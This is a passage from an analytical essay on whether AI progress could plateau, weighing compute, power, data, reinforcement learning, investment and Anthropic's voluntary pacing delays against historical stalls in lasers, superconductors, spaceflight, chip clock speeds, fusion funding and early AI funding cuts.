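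Compute can still be too scarce for a particular use. Anthropic's revenue grew at an annualised rate of 81-fold in the first quarter of 2026, and Todd expected that pace to end partly because there was too little compute to serve so many customers. Research competes with those customers for the same chips. Even so, Mowshowitz reports that METR observed no bottleneck by October that would stop progress at Anthropic from accelerating further, though Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks.

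Power and building sites are harder to expand quickly. Edelman and Ho, whom Whitfill and colleagues cite, expect compute growth to slow because lead times for larger projects are getting longer. Local opposition may lengthen them further. *Stanford's 100-year AI study says scaling is running out of road* (Constantin, 2026) reports that US voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures in early November 2026. Developers can build elsewhere, so the votes are better evidence of delay than of a fixed limit. If grid connections became the binding constraint, chips would sit idle for lack of power, and their price would start to fall even though developers still wanted to expand.

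### Data and the AI100 verdict

Constantin's article covers the third report of Stanford's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100), in which a panel of experts assesses the field every five years. The 2026 panel concluded that scaling had driven the main advances since 2021, but that new, high-quality data was running short and compute for frontier models had become too expensive.

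The panel's judgment is about a method. It expects the next advances to come from smarter algorithms, smaller models and more time for models to reason. Smith (2026), in *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream*, lists all 12 of the panel's conclusions. The last is that the next five years should be as surprising as the previous five if the current pace holds. Citing the panel as predicting a plateau in capabilities goes beyond what it concluded.

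Evidence from 2026 counts against even the narrower verdict. If a lack of text were holding back pretraining, loss should have fallen more slowly than before. Instead, OpenAI's record shows it falling about seven times as fast, which Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) call a remarkable acceleration in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*. The record covers only one company and does not show what the gains cost, so the panel could still be right that scaling has become too expensive for most developers.

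Developers can also make data. The Epoch AI post attributes much of the recent gain in training efficiency to better data, including text that other models generated for training. The amount of human-written text left on the internet is therefore a poor way to predict when data will run out.

A shortage of checkable tasks is more plausible, because reinforcement learning depends on them and few exist for work that calls for judgment. Such a shortage would slow progress on that work while programming and mathematics continued to improve. METR and Epoch found roughly this pattern, although neither has tested whether a lack of training tasks causes it.

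### Whether reinforcement learning was a one-off

The early-2026 post *METR Time Horizons* predicted a slowdown for a different reason. Before 2024, developers used very little of their training compute for reinforcement learning, so they could increase that amount enormously without using more compute overall, but they can do this only once.

Suppose reinforcement learning starts at 1% of a developer's training compute and grows tenfold every six months, while the total doubles. Its share rises to 5% after six months and 25% after a year. After 18 months it would need 125% of the total, which is impossible. Once reinforcement learning uses all the compute, it can grow only as fast as the total.

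The post predicted that the doubling time would return to about seven months in 2026 or 2027. Two years of faster growth would have left horizons about ten times as long as they would otherwise have been, and models would keep that gain. Growth would slow by only half, so even a lasting slowdown of this size would not count as a plateau. One reader noted in support that horizons at an 80% success rate seemed to have returned to their earlier growth rate after o3.

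METR's November estimate of one doubling every 3.6 months shows that the slowdown had not arrived during most of 2026, though it could still come in 2027. The faster pace does not refute the claim about reinforcement learning, because faster pretraining and AI research labour may have made up for the fading boost from reinforcement learning. Some of the newer gains may also be one-offs. Todd suspected that part of the lead held by Anthropic's Mythos came from an unusually large increase in training compute, since the model cost users about five times as much as earlier ones. Such an increase brings forward gains that would have come later, and a developer cannot repeat it every few months.

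The most useful evidence would be the share of compute that developers use for reinforcement learning. If that share stopped rising and horizons kept doubling at the same pace for another year, the one-off argument would have failed.

### Whether the money can keep up

US investment in AI reached $285.88 billion in 2025, according to Stanford HAI's *The 2026 AI Index Report*. The AI100 panel doubts that the returns justify spending on this scale, writing that "AI is not yet paying its way". Carollo and colleagues found that AI has had only small effects on US productivity so far. This doesn't imply that money is about to run out, because investors are paying for returns they expect later.

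A better test compares how fast revenue is growing with how fast spending on compute is growing. If compute prices fall by 30% a year, spending has to grow about 2.45-fold a year for compute to grow 3.5-fold a year. A company that spends $10 billion this year would need to spend about $880 billion in five years. If prices stop falling, spending has to grow 3.5-fold a year.

Revenue was growing faster than that in early 2026. By Todd's figures, which leave out Google's Gemini, the leading developers' revenue grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualised rate of 8-fold in early 2026. Much of the increase came from Anthropic, which was growing about tenfold a year while OpenAI grew three- to fourfold. Todd thought overall growth might slow to OpenAI's rate once Anthropic had no more market share to take. Growth at that rate would cover the bill if compute prices fell as usual,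 but only barely if they stayed flat.

Revenue can slow faster than spending because companies commit to chips and data centres years in advance. Investors then have to cover a growing share of the cost. The warning sign is companies' revenue growing more slowly than the payments they have committed to, and it should appear well before compute stops growing.

### Deliberate delays

Developers can also choose to use less compute, data, power or money than they could get. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must slow capability gains so that work on risks can keep up, and added that progress "will still seem fast" (Amodei, 2026).

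Parekh (2026) reports in *AI* that Anthropic has since delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on improving later ones. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, used its model of AI progress to estimate the effects of these measures. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) puts the effect of the six-week pretraining delay at a median of two to three days, and thinks the true figure is slightly higher. The effect is much shorter than the delay because Anthropic's researchers keep running experiments in the meantime and can use better methods when pretraining begins.

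Waiting periods have more effect because they apply to every new AI model. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) used the same model to estimate how much a waiting period would delay superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human.

| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research (Lifland) | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work (Lifland) | Delay to superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
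|---|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait for every new model | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60- to 90-day wait | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days (for 60 days) |

The two sets of estimates share a model, so neither confirms the other. Gould and Bostock's explanation is convincing, however. Researchers keep using the best model already in use, which is only slightly worse than the new one. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers the 14-day wait wholly inadequate as a safety measure.

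A voluntary delay this short could not be mistaken for a plateau for long. Even if it set capabilities back by the full six weeks, the time horizon would be about 0.4 doublings shorter, which is less than half a standard error when METR's intervals are wide. Anthropic's pretraining delay therefore would not explain a sharp slowdown in 2027.

A long, industry-wide agreement to slow AI progress could meet the definition of a plateau if developers complied. Lifland wants a pause in AI research followed by an international deal, and believes that many years of slower progress are necessary. A limit on pretraining loss would be less reliable. Larsen and colleagues warn that developers could game it, for example with a very capable model that never uses the letter Z. Such a model would predict ordinary text badly and so appear weaker than it was.

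### Catching up after a shortage

Progress after an interruption depends on what accumulated during it. The model by Whitfill and colleagues can illustrate this with two two-year interruptions. In the first, all research stops but the hardware available for it keeps growing 3.5-fold a year. In the second, research continues but hardware stops growing, then resumes growing at its old rate. The table compares the time horizon in each case with what it would have been without the interruption, assuming that r is 0.95 and that research effort adds up without waste.

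| Two-year interruption | Horizon when it ends | Horizon one year later |
|---|---|---|
| Research stops, hardware keeps growing | 34% of the uninterrupted level | 88% |
| Research continues, hardware stops growing | 19% | 14% |

In the first case, developers come back to about 12 times as much compute as they had before. Training with it immediately triples the horizon. They can then use it for experiments and quickly make up two years of missed algorithmic research, because in a fast-growing field most of the compute ever used for experiments was used recently. In the second case, developers have no built-up compute to use. Progress eventually returns to its old rate, but the field stays about two years behind where it would have been.

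Real shortages fall between these cases. If only power is short, chips can pile up and then be switched on together once the power connections are ready. They lose value while they sit unused, since at the usual rate of improvement a dollar buys about twice as much compute after two years. If chips are short, finished buildings may stand empty and cannot be used for training until the chips arrive. A loss of funding means fewer new chips and may scatter the researchers, whose knowledge the model does not include.

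Ideas can also accumulate during a compute shortage, and some become more useful when compute is plentiful again. The Epoch AI post describes an experiment comparing the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older design called the LSTM. The Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient in training runs of 10^15 operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. Researchers with little compute could therefore invent something whose main benefit appears only in a large run.

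They may not recognise it, because it would look unremarkable in small experiments. The experiment also stopped at 10^18 operations, far fewer than frontier training runs use, so the pattern it found may not hold at that scale. If the field has reached a true limit, neither stored chips nor untested ideas will restore the old pace.

The difference between the two cases matters for any agreement to slow AI down. If an agreement halted research for two years but let hardware accumulate, the halt would look like the start of a plateau, but most of the delay would be gone a year after the halt ended. If the agreement also stopped hardware growth, the delay would last.

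## How long technical stalls have lasted and what ended them

When a shortage slows a field down, the lead times for chips or power lines give some idea of how long the slowdown will last. No such timetable exists when a method is exhausted or people lose interest in the goal, so the best guide is what happened to other technologies that stopped improving.

In *Examples of Progress for a Particular Technology Stopping* (2023), AI Impacts, a research group that uses the history of technology to help forecast AI, examined eleven data series, including tractor fuel efficiency, bridge length and particle accelerator energy. It found 18 plateaus, which lasted from 5 to 53 years and averaged 21, and 23 periods of progress, which averaged 20 years.

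The 23 periods of progress averaged 20 years each, or about 460 years in total, and there were 18 plateaus. As a rough base rate, then, a technology that was still improving had about a 4% chance of stalling in any given year. Of the 18 plateaus, 14 lasted at least ten years and eight lasted at least twenty. The eleven technologies spent about 45% of their combined recorded history stalled.

### Why the base rate is only rough

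The 95% range of about 2.3% to 6.2% a year accounts only for chance, and it assumes that the 18 plateaus are a fair and independent sample, which they are not. Most of the series come from AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation*, which mainly studied technologies that looked likely to have advanced in sudden jumps. Records that jump also tend to stay flat between jumps, so this selection probably makes stalls look more common than they are. Eight of the 18 plateaus also began between 1933 and 1943. AI Impacts notes that the Second World War changed research priorities, so the war may account for several of them.

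AI Impacts identified the plateaus by looking at the charts, without a statistical test. Two of the 18 plateaus, both for particle accelerators, are slowdowns in which progress never stopped. The plateau in superconductors supposedly began in 1988, but researchers set new records in 1993 and 1994.

The survey also includes no lulls shorter than five years. It therefore shows how long stalls went on once they had lasted five years, but not what share of slowdowns get that far, which is a serious gap for anyone trying to tell a plateau from a temporary slowdown.

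At least three plateaus were still continuing when the data ended: tractors after 30 years, steam power plants after 10 and crewed altitude after 53. The true average is therefore longer than 21 years. If a stall has the same chance of ending every year, the best estimate of the average length is the total years spent stalled divided by the number of stalls that ended, which is 376 ÷ 15, or about 25 years.

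A forecast can start from the 4%, but the causes of individual stalls are a better guide to how long a new one might last.

### When people stopped trying

The survey's longest stall is in the greatest distance anyone has travelled from Earth. The record rose from 327 km in 1961 to about 377,000 km in 1968, and Apollo 13 raised it to 400,171 km in 1970 (AI Impacts, *Historic trends in manned altitude*, 2022). Apollo 13 went that far only because an oxygen tank exploded and NASA had to swing the crew around the Moon to get them home (Scientific American, *NASA's Artemis II astronauts are officially farther from Earth than any human*). Nobody went further until April 2026, when the crew of Artemis II reached 252,756 miles (about 406,800 km), compared with the old record of 248,655 miles given by NASA (2026). The record has grown by only 1.6% in 56 years, so progress has hardly recovered.

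Astronauts visited the Moon only between 1968 and 1972, as Ars Technica's *Artemis II broke Fred Haise's distance record* (2026) notes, and NASA's next vehicle, the Space Shuttle, could not leave low Earth orbit. Anyone following the programme in 1972, two years into the stall in the distance record, could see that nobody was paying for a longer trip, although no law of physics prevented one. They could have predicted a long stall from that, though probably not one of 56 years.

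AI Impacts' *Historic trends in structure heights* (2018), which tracks buildings separately, shows a 46-year stall in the height record for structures of all kinds. The stall began in 1963, when a television mast in North Dakota reached 628.8 m. Poland's Warsaw Radio Mast later beat that by less than 20 m, and the next big advance was the Burj Khalifa in Dubai, at about 830 m.

In June 1965, two years into this stall, the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) adopted a policy of presuming that any antenna tower above 2,000 feet (610 m) was against the public interest (reproduced by FindLaw). According to the FCC's *Antenna Tower Lighting and Marking Requirements*, this is not an absolute limit, and the aviation regulator applies a similar presumption. An observer in 1965 could therefore have expected few taller masts in the United States. The policy did not apply in other countries,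 but builders there also had little reason to go higher. The distance to the horizon grows with the square root of height, so a mast 10% taller reaches only about 5% further.

Counting only buildings gives quite different dates for the stall. The Progressive Policy Institute's *World's tallest buildings, 2600 BCE to present* lists no building taller than the Empire State Building of 1931 until 1972. The record then rises in 1974, 1998 and 2004, all during the supposed stall in structures.

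### When a method ran out

Few technologies have improved as fast as the laser did before 1976, when progress in its intensity stopped for 19 years. In the preceding 16 years, the most intense artificial light had become about ten billion times as intense, doubling roughly every six months. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in light intensity* (2020) gives a doubling time of four months.

Peak laser power stalled because very intense pulses damaged the amplifiers that produced them. Chirped pulse amplification solved this by stretching a very short pulse to a few billionths of a second, amplifying it while it is long and therefore less intense, and then compressing it again (*Petawatt pulses blast record*, 2003). By 2003 a Japanese team had used this method to reach a peak power of 0.85 petawatts, or 850 trillion watts. An observer in 1978 could have known that the limit was in the amplifier and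 not in light itself, but nobody could have said when the stall would end, because physicists did not demonstrate the new method until 1985.

Progress on superconductors, which carry electricity without resistance, has stalled more than once. These materials work only below a certain temperature, measured in kelvins (K), or degrees above absolute zero. Until 1986 the highest such temperature on record was below 30 K, and theory seemed to put the limit near there. Then researchers found a new class of ceramics that superconduct at much higher temperatures. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in the maximum superconducting temperature* (2020) reports that the record rose by 0.41 K a year before the discovery and 5.7 K a year after it.

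An observer who declared a plateau in 1990, two years after the survey's starting date, would have been too early, because the record reached 133 K at ordinary pressure in 1993 and 164 K under high pressure a year later. Declaring one in 1996 would have been right, but there was little evidence for it at the time. Physicists had no agreed theory of the ceramics from which to calculate a maximum temperature. They had long suspected that hydrogen would superconduct at high temperatures, but did not know which hydrogen compounds to make.

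*Room-Temperature Superconductivity at 298 K* (Song, Ma and colleagues, 2025) reports that progress on these compounds was slow for decades, until researchers could predict crystal structures by calculation. The record temperature for superconductivity under pressure began to rise again in 2015. Song and colleagues first found their compound by calculation. It superconducts at up to 298 K (25°C), but only at about 2.6 million times atmospheric pressure.

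The record superconducting temperature at ordinary pressure stood for 33 years, until Deng, Habamahoro and colleagues broke it with the same material that had set it in 1993 (*Ambient-pressure 151-K superconductivity in HgBa2Ca2Cu3O8+δ via pressure quench*, 2026). They squeezed the material, cooled it to 4.2 K and released the pressure quickly, which preserved some of the temperature gain from squeezing. The improved state is fragile. One sample's superconducting temperature fell from 147 K to 143 K after the researchers warmed it to room temperature. Even with the new record, the average gain since 1993 is only about 0.5 K a year, a tenth of the earlier pace.

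Optical fibre recovered much sooner. The survey tracks a fibre's data rate multiplied by the distance it carries the data, and this product stopped rising for only five years, starting in 1985. Before the recovery, faded signals had to pass through electronic repeaters, which turned them into electricity and back into light. Engineers usually credit the recovery to amplifiers that strengthen the light directly and to sending many colours of light down one fibre. Researchers demonstrated a practical amplifier of this kind in 1987, so an observer two years into the stall could already have read about the likely solution. Telephone companies also had an obvious reason to buy such amplifiers.

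In speech recognition, the restart is much better documented than the stall. The standard test was Switchboard, a collection of recorded telephone conversations. *English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines* (Saon, Kurata and colleagues, 2017) reports that deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers, had cut the share of words that programs got wrong from 14% to 8.0% and then 6.6% within a few years. IBM's own system reached 5.5%. IBM's Michael Picheny says that such improvements "used to take many years" (*IBM Speech Recognition Nears Human Rate*, Speech Technology). His remark suggests that progress was slow before deep learning, but not that it had stopped, and he doesn't say when the slow period began.

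Two years into any slow stretch in speech recognition in the 2000s, an observer would have known that people made far fewer errors than programs, so the programs were not close to a limit. It was harder to predict which method would replace the standard statistical ones. Researchers had tried neural networks on speech for decades without displacing those methods. Neural networks began to outperform them once researchers had enough computing power and data to train larger networks.

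Switchboard later became a poor guide for a different reason. Part of the remaining error came from mistakes in the test's reference transcripts. *Toward Zero Oracle Word Error Rate on the Switchboard Benchmark* (Faria, Janin and colleagues, 2022) corrected the transcripts and changed the scoring rules, and even commercial systems then had word error rates below 5%.

### When heat set the limit

A processor's clock speed is the number of cycles it runs each second, and faster cycles produce more heat. Lecture slides from the University of Missouri–St. Louis give the formula:

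power = activity × capacitance × voltage² × frequency

Activity is the share of the time that a transistor is switching, and capacitance is how much charge it stores at a given voltage. If engineers shrink a transistor to 70% of its former width, its capacitance also falls to about 70%, and it can switch about 1.43 times as often. If the voltage falls to 70% too, the transistor uses 0.7 × 0.7² × 1.43, or about half as much power as before. It also takes up half the area, so the chip gets no hotter. If the voltage stays the same, each transistor uses as much power as before, but twice as many fit into the same space, so each square millimetre gives off twice as much heat.

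For decades engineers lowered the voltage as they shrank transistors. By about 2005 they could not lower it much further, because transistors that switch on at very low voltages leak current even when they are off. According to KubeDojo's *The Multicore Wall*, Intel's chips reached 2 GHz (two billion cycles a second) in 2001. In January 2004, test samples of a planned Intel chip were using about 150 watts at 2.8 GHz, and in May Intel confirmed that it had cancelled its next single-core processors. In 2005, Intel and AMD both sold desktop chips with two cores, or processing units, instead of one faster core.

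Observers understood this stall almost immediately. Tom's Hardware's *The Mother of All CPU Charts 2005/2006* reported that the clock-speed race had "practically come to a standstill" and attributed this to heat. The chip designer Naffziger (2006) said in a December talk that scaling "doesn't bail us out any more". They were right to expect a long stall. Practical speeds stayed near 4 GHz for years, and the fastest desktop chips now reach only about 6 GHz, in short bursts.

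Computers kept getting more powerful after clock speeds stalled, because Moore's law continued and designers used the extra transistors to do more work in parallel. Modern AI runs on these parallel chips. Clock speed had been a good measure of progress only while faster clocks were the main way to make computers more powerful.

### Which signs foretold the outcome

The table shows what an informed observer could have known roughly two years into each stall. For superconductors, the stall is measured from the 1994 record to the first higher record at any pressure.

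| Record | Length of stall | Better method already demonstrated? | Known limit nearby? | Demand for further gains? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crewed distance from Earth | 56 years | Not needed | No | Very little |
| Height of structures | 46 years | Not needed | Only a legal one | Weak for masts |
| Light intensity | 19 years | No | Yes, in the amplifiers | Some |
| Superconducting temperature | 21 years | No | Unknown | Strong |
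| Optical fibre | 5 years | Yes | No | Strong |
| Clock speed | Over 20 years | No | Yes, from heat | Strong, but extra cores met much of it |
| Speech recognition | Uncertain | Neural networks, not yet better | No | Strong |

Stalls were long where demand had disappeared, and the loss of demand was visible early. But continuing demand did not guarantee a quick recovery. Superconductors would have been enormously valuable throughout their stall, yet researchers took about two decades to beat the record.

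Distance from a known limit helped predict how long a stall would last only when the limit was well understood. Engineers could measure how much heat a chip produced and how much a fan could remove, and their limit held. The 30 K limit on superconductors came from a theory that fitted the materials known at the time, and a new class of materials exceeded it. Crewed spaceflight didn't recover quickly even though it was far from any limit.

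The most encouraging sign that a stall would end was a better method that already worked in the laboratory, but only the optical-fibre case clearly supports this. Most promising laboratory results lead nowhere, so the right method is easier to pick out in hindsight. The AI alarm of November 2024 fits the same pattern, because OpenAI had released an early version of o1, its first reasoning model, two months before the reports that larger pretraining runs were disappointing.

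### Whether a faster-moving field recovers sooner

AI improves much faster than bridges or tractors, but that is little reason to expect its stalls to be shorter. Laser intensity doubled every few months and then did not rise for 19 years. The efficiency of steam power plants, which can never exceed 100% and so could not improve at anything like that pace, had two stalls of only five years. The speed of progress before a stall mostly shows how quickly people were exploiting the method they had, which is little guide to how long they will need to find another.

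The amount of research is a better reason to expect short stalls. Suppose that finding a replacement method takes as much research as the field would do in 20 years at its current level of effort. If effort grows at a continuous rate g, the search takes

years = ln(1 + 20 × g) ÷ g

| Growth in research effort during the stall | Length of the search |
|---|---|
| None | 20 years |
| 6.8% a year, as in chips | About 13 years |
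| Doubling every year | About 4 years |
| Tripling every year | About 3 years |

On these assumptions, a field that doubles its research effort every year finishes a search that would take 20 years at constant effort in less than five years, the point at which a stall counts as a plateau. The calculation is optimistic because it assumes researchers don't duplicate one another's work and investors keep paying for more research while results are poor. Some ideas also can't be pursued until another field develops the necessary tool, as work on the hydrogen compounds depended on methods of predicting crystal structures.

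AI differs from all seven cases because it can do some of its own research. During a stall, the models searching for a new method would not improve much. But developers could run more of them as long as computing power kept growing, so the search could still speed up.

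## What funding booms and busts reveal about technical progress

Crewed spaceflight stopped setting distance records because governments stopped paying for longer trips. But budgets alone can't reliably forecast a plateau, because a funding bust (a sharp and sustained fall in the money going into a technology) can come before a technical slowdown, come after one, or happen while the technology keeps improving. To tell which happened, we have to compare funding with a technical measure for the same years.

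### Fusion budgets and fusion records

Nuclear fusion, the process that powers the Sun, releases energy by joining light atomic nuclei. Most designs for a power plant use two heavy forms of hydrogen, deuterium and tritium. The fuel has to be a plasma, a gas so hot that electrons have separated from their nuclei, and it must stay hot and dense for long enough to release more energy than it took to heat. In 1955 the British engineer John Lawson worked out the conditions this requires. Physicists multiply three of the quantities involved to get a standard measure of progress:

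triple product = density × temperature × energy confinement time

Density is the number of nuclei per cubic metre. Temperature is in kiloelectronvolts (keV), each equal to about 11.6 million °C. Confinement time is the heat stored in the plasma divided by the rate at which it leaks out. In February 1995, the TFTR machine at Princeton combined a density of 6.6 × 10^19, a temperature of 43 keV and a confinement time of 0.28 seconds, for a triple product of 7.9 × 10^20.

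TFTR was a tokamak, a doughnut-shaped chamber in which magnetic fields hold the plasma away from the walls. *Continuing progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain* (Wurzel and Hsu, 2025) collects results from tokamaks and competing designs. The table compares some of the tokamak records with US spending on magnetic fusion, from PPPL's *OFES and DP Budgets for Fusion, 1953-2002*. Soviet, French and European programmes paid for three of the six machines.

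| Year | Machine | Triple product (10^18 keV s/m³) | US magnetic-fusion budget (millions of 1992 dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1969 | T-3 (Soviet Union) | 0.02 | 102 |
| 1974 | TFR (France) | 1.3 | 149 |
| 1978 | Alcator A (US) | 24 | 652 |
| 1984 | Alcator C (US) | 120 | 617 |
| 1991 | JET (Europe) | 610 | 292 |
| 1995 | TFTR (US) | 790 | 326 |

The record doubled about every 14 months between 1969 and 1984, then about every four years until 1995. No tokamak has beaten it since. The American Physical Society's *Unveiling the steady progress toward fusion energy gain* (2021) describes a similar pattern for fusion as a whole, with rapid progress from the 1960s to the 1990s and less steady growth afterwards.

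The slowdown after 1984 is partly an artifact of using the triple product as the measure. Wurzel and Hsu warn that extra density or confinement time cannot make up for a low temperature. Alcator C set its record at only 1.5 keV, while deuterium and tritium fuse well at roughly 10 to 30 keV. JET and TFTR were much hotter, so they were closer to a working reactor than their triple products suggest. A more direct measure is energy gain, the fusion power produced divided by the heating power put in. JET raised its gain from 0.12 in 1991 to 0.63 in 1997, which is still the tokamak record, although JET's later experiments were not designed to beat it.

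Funding had started to fall well before then. Congress increased the magnetic-fusion budget 6.7-fold in real terms between 1972 and 1977. *Congress and the Fusion Energy Sciences Program* (Rowberg, 2000) links the increase to early tokamak successes and the energy shortages of the 1970s. The budget stayed near its peak until 1984, then fell by two thirds over the next 15 years.

The worst year was 1996, when Congress cut the fusion budget by 32%. Presidential advisers had asked for at least $320 million a year, but a Senate committee replied that the money was not available, according to the American Institute of Physics. Conservatives in Congress considered the programme too speculative because a prototype plant might take another $10 billion and 40 years, the Los Angeles Times (1995) reported. Funding then stayed low. The Department of Energy's *Fusion Energy Sciences FY 2009 Congressional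 Budget* puts the 2008 figure at $287 million, roughly the same as in 1999 after inflation.

The fusion budget began to fall about ten years before the triple product stopped rising, and about twelve years before the record for energy gain was set, because physicists in the 1990s were still getting results from machines that governments had paid for during the boom. Congress authorised TFTR in 1975, for example, and the machine produced its best triple product 20 years later. An observer who looked only at the records would have thought fusion was healthy for a decade after the US stopped starting large new machines.

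### Whether underfunding caused fusion's stall

Many fusion researchers blame the field's stall on too little funding. Carlos Paz-Soldan, who directs Columbia University's fusion centre, argues that governments funded the field at a "sub-critical level" for two decades, and that the physics was never impossible (*Why Fusion was Always 30 Years Away*).

Fusion got less money than its planners had asked for. In 1979 the Department of Energy estimated that a demonstration plant could be running by 2000 for $11.9 billion in 1981 dollars. Congress adopted that date in a 1980 law but never provided the money for what *Historical Perspective on the United States Fusion Program* describes as a "$20 billion, 20 year" effort. PPPL's funding figures for 1981 to 2000 total about $5.0 billion when converted to 1981 dollars, or 42% of the department's estimate.

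It is unclear whether the full amount would have produced a power plant. Rowberg lists target dates that slipped even while the budget was rising. In 1967 a congressional committee expected scientists to show that fusion was feasible within about ten years. By 1974 officials had moved the target for the demonstration reactor from the mid-1990s to the late 1990s, and in 1976 they moved it to between 2005 and 2010. By 1984 the department was telling Congress that practical fusion was 40 to 50 years away, although that year's budget was still 92% of its peak. Some of the later delays may have reflected how much money officials expected to get, but expectations had fallen before the budget did.

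American cuts also can't explain why tokamaks elsewhere stopped setting records. By 2000, Europe and Japan each had a much larger programme than the United States and were running machines that had cost over a billion dollars. Their problem was the price of the next machine. Rowberg cites estimates of $100–500 million for one that extends a promising design's performance, and $0.5–3 billion for one that tests it as an energy source. A $3 billion machine would have taken the entire US fusion budget for 12 years at its 2000 level. Governments therefore pooled their efforts in a single international project, ITER. Wurzel and Hsu now list its main results for 2039.

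In laser fusion, lasers compress a small fuel capsule so quickly that it fuses before it can fly apart. Its funding history offers something close to an experiment, because Congress raised its budget 2.7-fold in real terms between 1995 and 1999 while cutting the budget for magnetic fusion. Most of the increase paid for the National Ignition Facility (NIF) in California, which the government wanted mainly for nuclear-weapons research.

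NIF was finished in 2009 and missed its target of reaching ignition by 2012. Its gain was still only 0.03 in 2019. It jumped to 0.69 in August 2021 and 1.5 in December 2022, the first time any controlled fusion experiment had released more energy than it took in. By April 2025 it had reached 4.13. The well-funded branch did break through, then, but it needed 13 years of work on a finished machine to do so. (These figures count only the laser light that enters the target. NIF draws roughly 300 megajoules from the grid to produce about 2 megajoules of light, so its best shot returned about 3% of the electricity.)

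Progress on some of the physics was also slow. In 1982 scientists discovered that a plasma suddenly holds its heat better once the heating power passes a threshold. For more than 40 years they had to estimate that threshold from past experiments because theory could not predict it reliably. *Physicists Finally Solve a 40-Year-Old Mystery About Fusion Plasma* (Lee, 2026) reports that a Swiss team has now published a model that can. Another advance came from outside fusion research. The ceramic superconductors of the late 1980s took decades to become practical magnet wire, and the stronger magnets they allow make a much smaller tokamak possible.

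The best explanation combines the two views. Difficult physics made the next machine enormous, and governments were unwilling to pay for it. More money in 1985 would probably have produced further tokamak records by about 2000. It is much less likely to have produced a power plant, which also needs materials that can survive constant neutron bombardment and a way to make its own tritium. The Kleinman Center for Energy Policy's *Bringing Fusion Energy to the Grid* notes that about 30 fission reactors supply the world with less than 4 kg of tritium a year. A plant with one gigawatt of fusion power would burn about 55 kg a year.

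The cut in fusion funding is little evidence of what Congress thought of fusion's technical prospects, because it mostly reflected the price of oil. Federal spending on all energy technologies fell by nearly 80% between 1978 and 1998, according to Visualizing Energy's *Is U.S. Department of Energy spending aligned with the nation’s needs?*. Magnetic fusion lost 68% over the same years, slightly less than energy research in general.

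### Private money returns to fusion

Private investors had put about $1.5 billion into fusion by 2020 and $9.8 billion by 2025, according to the Kleinman Center. The turning point was 2021, when Commonwealth Fusion Systems, an MIT spinout, raised $1.8 billion in one round. That was more than the US magnetic-fusion budget at its 1977 peak, roughly $1.1 billion in 2021 prices.

The surge began before NIF's gain passed 1, so that result cannot have started it. NIF's jump in August 2021 and Commonwealth's successful magnet test that September may have helped. Fusion companies raised $4.48 billion in the year to July 2026, the most in the six years of the industry's survey (World Nuclear News, *Fusion industry raised USD4.5 billion in past year, report says* (2026)). Commonwealth raised a further $1 billion that August (World Nuclear News, *Commonwealth Fusion Systems raises a further USD1 billion*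 (2026)). Nobody has yet proved the technology at commercial scale, according to Marshall's *Fusion investments surge 69 percent as first company goes public* (2026).

Nearly half the companies in the survey use magnetic confinement, the approach whose records date from the 1990s. Their investors are betting on machines that don't exist yet. Commonwealth's tokamak, SPARC, is about 80% complete, according to its chief executive in *Commonwealth Fusion Systems aims to complete demonstration reactor with $1B funding round* (Trabish, 2026). The design values that Wurzel and Hsu list for SPARC imply a triple product about eight times TFTR's. NIF is still the only machine to have achieved net fusion energy, as Commonwealth acknowledges in *Why CFS is confident we’ll demonstrate net fusion energy* (Shankland, 2026). The present boom is therefore evidence of what investors expect, and no tokamak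 has yet confirmed those expectations.

### AI's cuts in the 1960s and 1970s

Machine translation was the first part of AI to lose its funding. US agencies had spent about $20 million on it by 1966, when a scientific panel called ALPAC reported that machine translation was slower, less accurate and about twice as expensive as human translation. After these disappointing results, American funding mostly stopped, and it did not return in significant amounts until researchers began to build statistical translators around 1990.

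The cuts of the 1970s are harder to interpret. In the usual account, AI had two "winters", or periods of reduced funding and interest (the term dates from a 1984 debate, according to Wikipedia's *AI winter*), and the first began after the mathematician James Lighthill wrote a critical report for a British research council in 1973. The historian Thomas Haigh disputes this account in *There Was No 'First AI Winter'*, published in Communications of the ACM.

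The council had commissioned Lighthill to justify withdrawing money from one laboratory in Edinburgh, so the report is poor evidence of an independent technical verdict. In the United States, a new law barred the Pentagon's research agency, ARPA, from funding work without a direct military use. The agency, renamed DARPA, attached more conditions to its grants. It had reportedly spent more on AI than the rest of the world combined, mostly at MIT and Stanford, so a change in its rules could hurt the best-known laboratories whatever their results.

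DARPA's speech programme shows how loosely money and results could be connected. The agency spent about $15 million over five years on developing programs to understand spoken sentences. In 1976 Harpy, built at Carnegie Mellon University, beat the programme's target by understanding about 95% of test sentences with a vocabulary of 1,011 words. DARPA still did not fund the planned follow-up. It had some grounds for doubt, since Harpy could handle only sentences that fitted a narrow grammar.

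Haigh argues that the field as a whole kept growing. SIGART, the AI group within the main American computing society, had 1,241 members in 1973 and about 3,500 by mid-1978. Its membership grew by about 23% a year over that period, which should have been the worst of the winter, compared with about 19% a year over the previous four years. The full society's membership grew by less than 50% between 1969 and 1978. The phrase "artificial intelligence" also became steadily more common in books during the 1970s.

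This is good evidence against a general collapse of interest, but membership costs little and doesn't measure funding or technical progress. Haigh accepts that the elite laboratories may have suffered. Their graduates wrote many of the memoirs, which could explain why cuts at a few places are remembered as a winter for the whole field. Technical results from the period are consistent with Haigh's view. In a 1979 test on meningitis cases, experts approved 65% of the treatments chosen by MYCIN, a program from Stanford, and between 42.5% and 62.5% of those chosen by Stanford's medical staff.

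### The expert-systems bust of the late 1980s

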